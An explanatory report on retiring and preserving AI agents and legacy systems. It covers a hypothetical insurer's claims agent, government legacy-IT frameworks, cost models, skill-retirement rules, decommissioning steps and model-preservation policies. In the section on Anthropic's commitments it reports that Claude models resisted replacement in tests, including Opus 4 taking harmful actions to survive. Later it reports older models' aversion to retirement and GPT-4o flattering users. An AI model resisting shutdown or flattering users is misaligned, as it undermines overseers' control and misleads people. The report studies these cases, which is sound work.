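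One way to isolate a component is to put it behind a controlled interface, a small program that handles every request to it. Suppose the insurer builds one around the agent's memory store. The finance department's spreadsheet would request last month's payouts from the interface, which would find them, check that they looked plausible and return them in a fixed format. If the insurer then blocked every other route to the store, any undeclared consumer would stop working, and its owner would probably complain. That would be disruptive, but it would reveal consumers that the agent's tests can't. The insurer could later replace the store without changing the spreadsheet, as long as the new store held the same figures.

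An abstraction layer for changing models, which Hydari and colleagues call a model gateway, is another controlled interface. They also suggest giving an agent less freedom the more damage it could do. An agent might sort letters on its own and schedule payments within set limits, but need a person's approval for any changes it proposes to important records.

The insurer could make the claims agent propose payments instead of releasing them, and nobody would need to understand its prompt to make that change. But staff would then have to approve 200,000 claims a year. At two minutes each, that would take about 6,700 hours, or four full-time clerks.

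### Sorting systems by value and quality

Software engineers often start by comparing a system's value to the business with its technical quality. Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* sorts old systems into four groups along these lines:

| | Low technical quality | High technical quality |
|---|---|---|
| High business value | Improve or replace | Maintain as normal |
| Low business value | Scrap | Keep while it is cheap to run |

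The insurer's well-tested mail classifier belongs at the top right and its claims agent at the top left. The rejected damage-estimate tool has little value and uses old prices, so the insurer should scrap it. The grid is useful for a quick first sort because it helps direct money to systems that are both important and in poor condition.

The grid can mislead an owner who doesn't know who uses a component. The memory store looks less valuable than it is if nobody in IT knows that the finance department's forecast uses it. The grid also leaves out danger. An unused tool that can still release payments may need attention sooner than a badly written but harmless program that the whole company relies on.

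### How governments rank their old systems

The British government designed a framework to measure that danger. Under the Central Digital and Data Office's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework* (2023), departments scored each old system on seven criteria for the likelihood of trouble, such as expired support, missing skills and known security flaws, and on six for the impact, such as financial loss and harm to the public. Likelihood scores ran from 1 to 6 and impact scores from 1 to 5.

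For each group, the department took the average of the mean score and the highest score, then multiplied the two results. Systems that scored 16 or more, out of a possible 30, were "red-rated" and became the top priority for urgent modernisation or replacement. Including the highest score keeps the mean from hiding one severe problem. For example, a system that scores 6 for missing skills and 1 for everything else has a mean likelihood of only 1.7, but a final likelihood score of 3.9.

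The thresholds suit a government better than a company. Suppose the original, smaller insurer gives its claims agent 6 for missing knowledge, 6 for security flaws, 5 for ending support and low scores for the rest. The likelihood score is 4.7. The framework's lowest band for financial impact includes losses of up to £5 million, so the impact score might be only 2.4. Multiplying the two scores gives about 11, far below a red rating, even though a £4 million loss might ruin the company. An insurer that borrowed the method would need impact bands that match its own size.

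In August 2026 the government replaced the framework's definition of legacy. Under *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, a system that fails any one of seven criteria is legacy and needs urgent attention. A system is "action-required" if it will become legacy within 12 months unless somebody acts, and the rest are "accepted". The "action-required" category fits an agent whose hosted model has a shutdown date.

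The new criteria drop past failures and add reliance on another legacy system. The addition makes sense for agents, because a well-written agent may depend on an old tool that nobody can fix. It could also spread the label very widely. If the claims agent is legacy, the finance department's forecast becomes legacy too, and so does anything that relies on the forecast. A yes-or-no classification takes less work than 13 scores, but a department can't use it to decide which of its legacy systems to fix first.

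In scoring legacy systems, simplicity may matter more than precision, because UK government departments struggled to keep their scores up to date. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports that departments had assessed 319 central government systems and rated nearly a quarter of them red. Those assessments required more than 4,000 scores. A minister told the House of Lords in April 2026 that the government had suspended reporting the previous year because of the burden on departments. The government therefore had no full account of which systems departments had since fixed or closed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

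The scores also measured risk better than waste. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter to a parliamentary committee which acknowledged that the framework didn't reliably show where manual workarounds and duplicated staff effort were greatest.

US federal agencies have struggled to finish modernising the old systems they have identified. For *Information Technology* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems named on 16 attributes and examined the plans for the 11 with the worst scores. A complete plan had to include milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what would happen to the old system.

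Of the 11 federal systems GAO chose, three had complete modernisation plans, six had incomplete plans and two had none. Modernisation was already under way on seven of the eight without complete plans. None of the eight had fully settled what would happen to the old system, so agencies could end up paying to run the old and new systems together. These proportions don't describe federal systems in general, because GAO deliberately chose the worst cases.

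Even a long effort may not produce a replacement. According to GAO, the Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records. It abandoned three attempts and paused the fourth in 2023, after five medical centres had received the new system. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring agencies to write plans for their most critical old systems. A bill introduced in April 2026 would require five-year plans and an inventory of every legacy system, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise*.

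### A cost comparison

Scores can help the larger insurer decide which system to examine first, but not whether replacing it is worth the money. Suppose the old claims agent costs $120,000 a year to run, including occasional model changes, and each year it has a probability p of a serious failure, such as a large data theft, that would cost $5 million.

Replacing the agent would cost $600,000 once, including the risk of a bad migration. The new agent would then cost $180,000 a year, including its remaining risk. It costs more to run because the insurer would pay people to maintain it properly. Replacement therefore saves this amount each year:

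yearly saving = p × $5 million − $60,000

Dividing $600,000 by the yearly saving gives the time the replacement takes to pay for itself.

| Yearly chance of a serious failure | Yearly cost of keeping the agent | Yearly saving from replacing it | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $170,000 | −$10,000 | Never |
| 4% | $320,000 | $140,000 | 4.3 years |
| 10% | $620,000 | $440,000 | 1.4 years |

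The yearly saving is positive once p is above 1.2%, but the insurer recovers its money within five years only if p is at least 3.6%. A manager could honestly believe any of the three values in the table. Two years without a serious failure hardly help to choose between them, because the chance of that record is 98% if p is 1% and 81% if p is 10%. So two managers who agree on every price could reach opposite decisions because neither knows p.

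Keeping an old system safe can be expensive. In *Cabinet Office signs six-figure deal for dashboard to track progress*, Trendall (2024) reports that the British Cabinet Office was spending over £7 million a year to maintain four red-rated systems and reduce their risks.

Organisations can also expect too much from a replacement. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers a federal fund that had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025. The projects had saved $13.5 million so far, but more than half weren't meant to save money, and most of the expected savings were due in 2027 or later. Of the six completed projects that were expected to save money, four had missed their targets or were on course to miss them.

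If the replacement cost the insurer 50% more than planned, the payback time at p = 4% would rise from 4.3 years to 6.4. By then the new agent might need replacing as well.

Isolating the agent can change the result even if the insurer can't estimate p more precisely. Suppose that limiting the agent to one policy per claim would cut the cost of a serious failure from $5 million to $1 million. At p = 4%, keeping the agent would then cost $160,000 a year, less than running the new one. The insurer should work out what such cheap limits would achieve before it pays for a replacement.

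An average cost may also understate the danger, because a company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss might reasonably pay more than that average to avoid it.

### Buying information and waiting

Because the decision depends so heavily on p, it may be worth paying for a better estimate. Suppose the insurer looks five years ahead and thinks p is equally likely to be 1%, 4% or 10%. Keeping the agent would then cost $850,000, $1.6 million or $3.1 million, an average of $1.85 million. Replacing it would cost $1.5 million whatever p is, so without more information the insurer should replace it.

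If the insurer could find out p exactly, it would keep the agent whenever p was 1% and save $650,000. The chance that p is 1% is one in three, so perfect information is worth about $217,000. No real investigation is perfect, but suppose one correctly identifies a 1% risk 80% of the time and mistakes a higher risk for a 1% risk 10% of the time. It would still be worth about $117,000, so the insurer should be willing to spend $40,000 on it.

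The investigation might include a security test, a search for undeclared consumers and a check of several hundred past claims. Much of this work would be useful whatever the insurer decided, because a replacement also needs test claims and a list of users. But information about p is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If every plausible value were above 3.6%, the insurer would replace the agent anyway, so finding the exact figure would waste money.

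Waiting can also have value, since a replacement is hard to undo and may become cheaper. At p = 4%, waiting a year would give up $140,000 in savings. If better AI tools cut the price of replacement from $600,000 to $400,000 in that time, the insurer would be $60,000 ahead. At p = 10%, a year's delay costs $440,000, which is more than the $200,000 price cut would save, so the insurer should replace the component now.

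The price could fall that much. According to Beyond the Vote, the government's letter described a pilot at the environment department in which AI tools did nine months of work on old code in four weeks. This is the government's own account of one pilot, and rewriting code is only part of a migration. The insurer also can't wait past a supplier's shutdown date. If it waits at all, it should limit the agent's powers in the meantime and set a date to review the decision.

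### When to retire a skill

Retiring a single skill is a smaller decision, and the insurer can test it by running the agent with and without the skill. An unchanged score is not enough reason to retire the skill, because it can occur in two very different situations.

Suppose the agent has a skill for reading surveyors' reports and another for valuing damage to listed buildings, and its accuracy is the same with or without either one, so the gain is zero for both. It reads 95% of the reports correctly because the model has absorbed what the first skill teaches, so retiring that skill is sensible. It values the damage correctly in only 10% of cases because the second skill has never worked. Retiring the second skill wouldn't immediately make the agent worse, but it might lead the insurer to believe that the agent no longer needs help with these claims. The insurer should repair that skill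 or send the claims to a clerk.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, studied how often a rule based on gain leads to this mistake. They took skills from a public collection, had an AI model write a test task for each one, and scored four open-weight models on the tasks with and without the skills. They compared a published rule, which retires a skill when its gain is within 10 percentage points of zero, with their own rule, which retires a skill when the model scores at least 80% without it.

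A high score without the skill might mean only that the task was easy. The researchers therefore trusted a task only if at least one other model scored over 10 points higher with the skill than without it. Of the tasks on which the main model scored at least 80% without the skill, just 53% passed this check.

Of the 844 skills with a trusted task, 73 were "uncovered", meaning the main model scored below 40% both with and without the skill. The gain rule retired 42 of these and the unaided rule retired none. That comparison favoured the unaided rule, because a skill counted as uncovered only if the unaided score was low. For a fairer test, the researchers took skills that had two tasks, applied each rule to one task and used the other to judge whether the skill was uncovered. The gain rule wrongly retired 45% of the uncovered skills and the unaided rule 14%.

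Those percentages come from only 29 decisions, so they represent about 13 mistakes against 4. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 to 52 percentage points. The unaided rule probably avoids this mistake more often, but it isn't clear by how much.

A combined rule retired a skill only if the gain was near zero and the model scored at least 70% with the skill. It made even fewer mistakes in the same test, wrongly removing 7%. It also kept useful skills, whereas the unaided rule retired 39 that raised the main model's score by at least 10 points, because the model already did well without them. An insurer might want to keep a short skill that raises the share of correct payments from 82% to 95%. The unaided rule is better when the library is so large that every extra skill makes the right one harder to find.

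Wang and colleagues couldn't show that the choice of rule affected ordinary work. On SkillsBench, deleting the 18 skills their rule selected raised the average score by 0.2 points, and deleting the 31 that a version of the gain rule selected lowered it by 0.6. Either change could be due to chance, whereas deleting every skill lowered the average by 19.1 points.

How a team scores its tests can matter as much as the rule. That version of the gain rule counted a run as a success only if it passed every item on the checklist. For 28 of the 31 skills, no run passed every item with or without the skill, so the gain was zero even when the skill had raised the number of items passed.

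Testing a skill on several tasks is also better than repeating one task. Wang and colleagues estimated that running one task three times would misclassify 16.1% of skills, compared with 11.4% for running three tasks once each. For 37% of skills, the unaided rule's classification varied by model, so the insurer should hide a retired skill from the agent instead of deleting the file, and test it again when the model changes.

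These tests cover one skill at a time, but an agent may use several at once. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles this by randomly withholding each skill from some attempts at a task while training a model. The system retires a skill for planning a whole task only if the skill no longer helps and the model usually succeeds without it. It permanently removes harmful skills and leaves new ones alone until it has enough evidence to judge them. The insurer could also randomly withhold skills on its test claims, without training a model.

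Prompt instructions can cause the same confusion. If deleting the garden-shed rule changes nothing in the tests, the model may already refuse shed claims without it, or it may never have followed the rule. The insurer can find out which by checking whether the agent refuses those claims.

### Rules that affect the choice

Official guidance covers how to retire an AI system in more detail than when to retire it. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely and without creating new risks. It also calls for somebody to be responsible for switching off a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. The framework is voluntary and sets no threshold for that decision, but an orphaned agent would still fall short of it because nobody is responsible for switching the agent off.

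Banks have had more detailed guidance. From 2011, US regulators expected them to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and to review each one at least once a year. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks have to decide for themselves how to apply its principles to agents. An insurer could still copy the inventory and the yearly review, which would give it a regular occasion to consider whether to keep each component.

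The EU's AI Act may give owners a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the Act's high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Amendments in 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which gives companies longer to put systems into service under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them, and the Act's bans on certain uses apply to old systems too.

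The Act lists pricing life insurance for individuals as a high-risk use, but not settling household claims. Suppose the larger insurer also has an old agent that prices life insurance for customers in France, with the same costs and risks as the claims agent. If a replacement had to meet the high-risk rules, and this added a one-time cost of $200,000 plus $50,000 a year, the payback time at p = 4% would rise from 4.3 years to 8.9. The insurer might then keep the old agent, even if it had worse records and weaker tests than the new one would.

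There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The people who built an old system may have left, with nobody else able to write the documents the law requires. Applying the rules to every old system at once could also force companies to close useful services or replace them in a hurry.

The benefit of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. A small security patch probably doesn't count, so keeping the exemption is a poor reason to leave known flaws in place. A new model might count if it changes how the agent sets prices. If so, an agent that uses a hosted model could lose the exemption when the supplier retires that model.

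## Shutting a system down and deciding what to keep

AWS will stop running Mixtral 8x7B on 30 March 2027, and the insurer's claims agent will stop working then too. But the agent's service account will still be able to release payments, and the finance department's forecast will keep using old claim summaries. Suppose the insurer has built a replacement on a newer model and wants to shut down the old agent properly before that date.

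### Finding who depends on the agent

The team can start by searching the logs for everything that calls the agent or reads its data. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends auditing the last 60 days of activity, including the agent's interactions with other agents. That would reveal daily and weekly users, and probably the monthly forecast if the memory store logs who reads it. But a 60-day audit, like a three-month log, would probably miss a job that runs once a year. For example, the insurer might use the summaries every January in a report to its reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The team should search at least 13 months of logs, or ask each department what it produces once a year.

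Logs usually record a credential rather than a person, so they are less useful when several programs share the same credential. Another of IT Brew's interviewees recommends a separate key for each agent. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model, which helps them find programs that still call a retiring model. The export can't show who reads those programs' output.

The search may also turn up disagreements. Finance might want to keep the memory store for another year while IT wants to close it next month. TechTarget's *4 shutdown risks that complicate legacy modernization* points out that a replacement project usually has a sponsor and a budget, while the shutdown of the old system can become a collection of leftover tasks. The insurer therefore needs one named owner who can settle such disputes and refuse further delays, though that owner can consult only the users who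 have been found.

The owner then announces a date, say 1 February. An email reaches only the people on the list, so the insurer could also put a notice at the top of every claim summary. People reading the summaries would see it, but a program would probably ignore it.

Short planned outages can reveal those programs. The insurer might switch the agent off for an hour, then a day, then a week, while clerks handle urgent claims. An outage will affect a program that reads the summaries at nine every Monday only if it covers that time. A week-long outage at the end of the month should affect the finance department's forecast, but a week chosen at random has only a 2% chance of affecting a yearly job.

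For this test, the team has to block access to the memory store as well as stop the agent. Otherwise the finance spreadsheet could still open the store and find last week's summaries, and nothing would seem wrong. The block should produce a clear error, because a program might treat an empty list as a month without claims. Some programs hide even clear errors, as Kim found with retired models, so the team should check which credentials the store rejected during the outage rather than rely on complaints.

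### Moving the work and removing access

The insurer could first send 5% of claims, about 100 a month, to the new agent and have clerks check every result. This would catch common faults that the tests missed. But after 100 claims without a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, and the sample might contain no subsidence claims.

If the new agent fails, the insurer needs to be able to return to the old one. Bourgault advises deactivating the old agent without removing it, and archiving its prompts and other settings so that staff can restore it quickly. Returning gets harder over time, because the old agent's memory store won't contain anything customers have written to the new one. Copying new notes into the old store would help. The insurer can't return to the old agent through Bedrock after 30 March, so if it switches agents on 1 February,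 it has 57 days to discover a serious problem.

Some staff may keep using the old agent to check the new one's payments. According to TechTarget, this habit is useful if it exposes real faults in the replacement, but people may also keep doing it because they find the old system more comfortable. The owner could ask those staff to record each payment on which the two agents differ and which one was right. A month with no mistakes by the new agent would be a good reason to stop the checks.

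Many claims will still be open on the day of the switch, roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If 2,000 claims arrive each month, or about 67 a day, and each stays open for an average of nine days, about 600 will be open. Help Net Security recommends sorting an agent's unfinished work by whether anyone can undo it. A clerk can discard a draft letter, but may struggle to recall a payment that the bank is already processing.

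The greatest danger is that both agents pay the same claim. To avoid this, the insurer could send all new claims to the new agent, give the old one two weeks to finish the claims it already has, and pass any that remain to clerks. The payment tool should also reject a second payment for the same loss. Sorting the queue won't reveal work the old agent does outside it, such as producing the summaries that finance uses.

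Once the last old claim closes, the owner can disable the service account. This is normally reversible, and the owner can delete the account after 30 March. If the agent shares a token with other programs, the team should give those programs new tokens before cancelling the shared one. The team should also look for settings that make one system trust another, because deleting the agent may leave them in place. IT Brew gives the example of an agent with a Microsoft identity that Google's cloud service accepts.

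Someone should then try every old credential and confirm that it fails. The test should run from the agent's usual machine, because a firewall might block a test from another machine even if the credential still works. Some tokens work until they expire, even after revocation, so the tester should try again the next day.

The test can't cover credentials that nobody listed. A Help Net Security article suggests recording when the owner disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something is still using the agent's access. A Sprinto employee wrote the article, and Sprinto sells software for managing such records, but a small insurer could make this comparison by hand.

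Archiving comes last, and practitioners disagree about how much to keep. A security director quoted by IT Brew describes cleaning up an agent almost "as if the agent never existed", whereas Bourgault wants its prompts archived. The insurer can follow both recommendations by removing all the agent's access and storing its records separately.

### Why a final snapshot can't explain an earlier decision

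The simplest archive, a copy of the agent on its last day, may be of little use in a dispute. Help Net Security explains why with a hypothetical agent that helps decide loan applications for 18 months before a more accurate model replaces it. Two years later, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks for the reason. The lender has a record of the refusal, but the reason depends on the model, prompt, data, tools and lending policy in use on the day of the refusal. Any of these may have changed by the agent's last day.

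Suppose the claims agent paid £1,200 for a kitchen floor in 2025, the damage-estimate tool later stopped including VAT, and an auditor questions the payment in 2028. If the auditor runs the final copy on the same letter, it produces £1,000, and the correct payment looks £200 too high. Although the prompt may be identical, the tool has changed since the payment, and the memory store has changed after every claim.

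Keeping every dated version of the prompt and tools would solve only part of the problem, because the auditor would also need to know what the policy database returned in 2025. The customer may have changed her cover since then. The insurer therefore has to save a record when each decision is made, containing the text sent to the model, the model's exact version, the result of every tool call and the output. If each record were 100 kilobytes, 24,000 claims a year would take up 2.4 gigabytes. The insurer is more likely to lose these records through routine deletion than through lack of space.

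Even a complete record doesn't show how the model reached its decision, and the reason given in the agent's letter might not be what determined the result. For most complaints, though, the question is whether the refusal was right under the policy, and a person can judge that from the evidence in the record.

### Five levels of preservation

| Level | What somebody keeps | What it allows | Main limit |
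|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Inputs, versions, tool results and output for each decision | Checking a particular refusal | Can't show how the agent would have treated a different letter |
| Full configuration | Every dated version of the prompts, tools, skills, memory, code and settings | Finding out when a rule changed | Can't reproduce behaviour without the model |
| Stored weights | The model's learned numbers | Restoring the model later | Produces nothing until somebody sets up software and hardware to run it |
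| Runnable copy | The whole system in a closed test environment | New experiments on old cases | Needs upkeep and doesn't serve customers |
| Continued service | The live system | Ordinary use | Needs full maintenance and security |

With most hosted models, no single organisation can keep all of this, because only the supplier has the weights and only the customer has the full configuration. The insurer can, because Mixtral 8x7B is an open-weight model that it can download. Before 30 March, it should compare its own copy's outputs with those from Bedrock, since a difference in set-up could change some results.

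Storing a model costs far less than keeping it in service. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion weights, which take up about 94 gigabytes at two bytes each. If storage costs 2p per gigabyte a month, keeping the weights costs about £23 a year. If a machine that can run the model costs £3 an hour, running it for four hours a month costs £144 a year, and running it continuously costs about £26,000. A reason that easily justifies storing a model may therefore be far too weak to justify keeping it in service.

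### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. It said it would keep the transcripts with a report on the model's use.

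Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by ethical means but took harmful actions when the test left no other option. The fourth reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

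The safety argument is that a model may be less likely to resist retirement if retirement is less final. This is plausible, but the announcement includes no test of whether the promise changes any model's behaviour. Storing the weights costs little enough to be reasonable without such evidence, especially since the other reasons for keeping them don't depend on it.

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before making the announcement. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page.

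Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. After retiring the model on 5 January 2026, the company kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months and said it would review but not edit them. It made no similar promise for other models, although as of October 2026 it still hoped to make past models publicly available again at some point.

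The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the original promises "excellent first steps" and asked for some continued access to old models. The Decoder complained in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that it was becoming harder to tell philosophical caution from marketing. Both can be right, since a newsletter may attract publicity while the stored weights remain useful to researchers. The greater weakness is that the promise is voluntary and needn't outlast the company.

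### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests spread on the social network X under the tag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says only paying subscribers got it back.

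On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand among people who had the choice. If it counts all users and one in 20 paid for access, 2% of paying users would have chosen GPT-4o each day.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and educational institutions could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions). OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models. Developers could still call dated versions of GPT-4o from their own programs, but OpenAI will shut down the last of these on 14 January 2027.

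Two studies examined why people protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a clear reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an established relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

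Neither study can show how most users felt, because both selected posts with the campaign's tag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's averaged about ten per account. The studies are better evidence that a committed group had several reasons for campaigning, some of which a more capable model wouldn't address.

Lai also found that posts describing a forced loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. This suggests that longer notice or an optional transition might have reduced the anger. The evidence is weak because Lai measured both by searching for particular words, and someone who complains about losing a choice will often mention a right to choose in the same post.

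Some critics thought OpenAI was right to remove GPT-4o because they considered it unsafe. VentureBeat reports one argument that the model's training made it prone to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. On this view, the campaign to save the model was a symptom of this problem, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. OpenAI had already reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable.

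The flattery is a serious concern, but the campaign is poor evidence of harm, because people would also campaign to keep a model that had helped them. To tell whether GPT-4o harmed or helped its users, researchers would need to compare how people fared with it and with other models. Researchers outside OpenAI can't fully do this, because the company changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT over time and, as Wu reports, never released a dated version of the final ChatGPT model. The newest dated version is from November 2024.

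### Reasons to preserve, and the risks

The strongest reason to keep decision records is accountability. A customer whose insurance claim the agent wrongly refused can still need the money after the agent is shut down. Other evidence may be enough to settle a simple case, but without records the insurer can't easily find everyone affected by the same mistake.

These records also create the greatest privacy risk, because they contain customers' letters, addresses and losses. The insurer might keep them for six years, the usual time limit for suing over a contract in England, and then delete them. Help Net Security notes that companies may need to keep some of an agent's stored data for audits but can delete the rest on the day they retire the agent.

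Researchers often need the model itself. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts about GPT-4o. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o mini in January 2027, other researchers can still check the method and the saved labels, but they can't repeat the classification through OpenAI's standard service. A supplier could solve this by occasionally running old models for approved researchers, which should cost much less than keeping them available to everyone.

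Stored weights can be stolen. A thief who copies them can run the model without the supplier's safeguards, and the supplier can't recall the copy. If, for example, each stored copy has an independent 0.5% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft over 20 years is about 10% with one copy and 26% with three. But a single copy is easier to lose in a fire or a technical failure. Theft could do great harm if the model can break into company networks, but it would matter little for a model like Mixtral 8x7B, whose weights anyone can already download.

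Users' attachment to a model is mainly a reason to keep running it, because storing its weights doesn't help somebody who misses talking to it. It is also the most expensive reason to act on. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Each one needs machines loaded with its own weights, even if few people use it. A supplier could reasonably offer a long transition and a way for users to move their conversations elsewhere, without promising to run every model forever.

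A thing has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. If a model has moral status and permanent loss would harm it, storing its weights could prevent that harm cheaply. If the harm comes from no longer running, storage helps only if somebody restarts the model. A model that can suffer might also suffer from its work, so keeping it in service isn't clearly kinder.

*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. The essay is unfinished, and the research group she wrote it for didn't review it. Training is a simpler explanation for the change, since Anthropic says it relies partly on training models to respond to retirement more positively. Training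 also shaped the older models' answers, so neither group's answers are good evidence of what the models experience, if they experience anything.

Keeping a runnable copy is also dangerous because somebody may restart it when the replacement fails. If that happened at the insurer on a busy Friday after a storm, the old agent would return with unpatched packages and the £250 excess, and it could overpay hundreds of customers before Monday. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it, which shows how quickly pressure from users can reverse a withdrawal, whether or not the model is safe.

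The insurer can make a hasty restart harder by keeping the archived agent on a separate machine with no working credentials and no connection to the payment system. An auditor could still run old claims through it. Anyone who wanted it to pay customers again would have to request a new service account, and the approver could check what had changed since the agent last ran.
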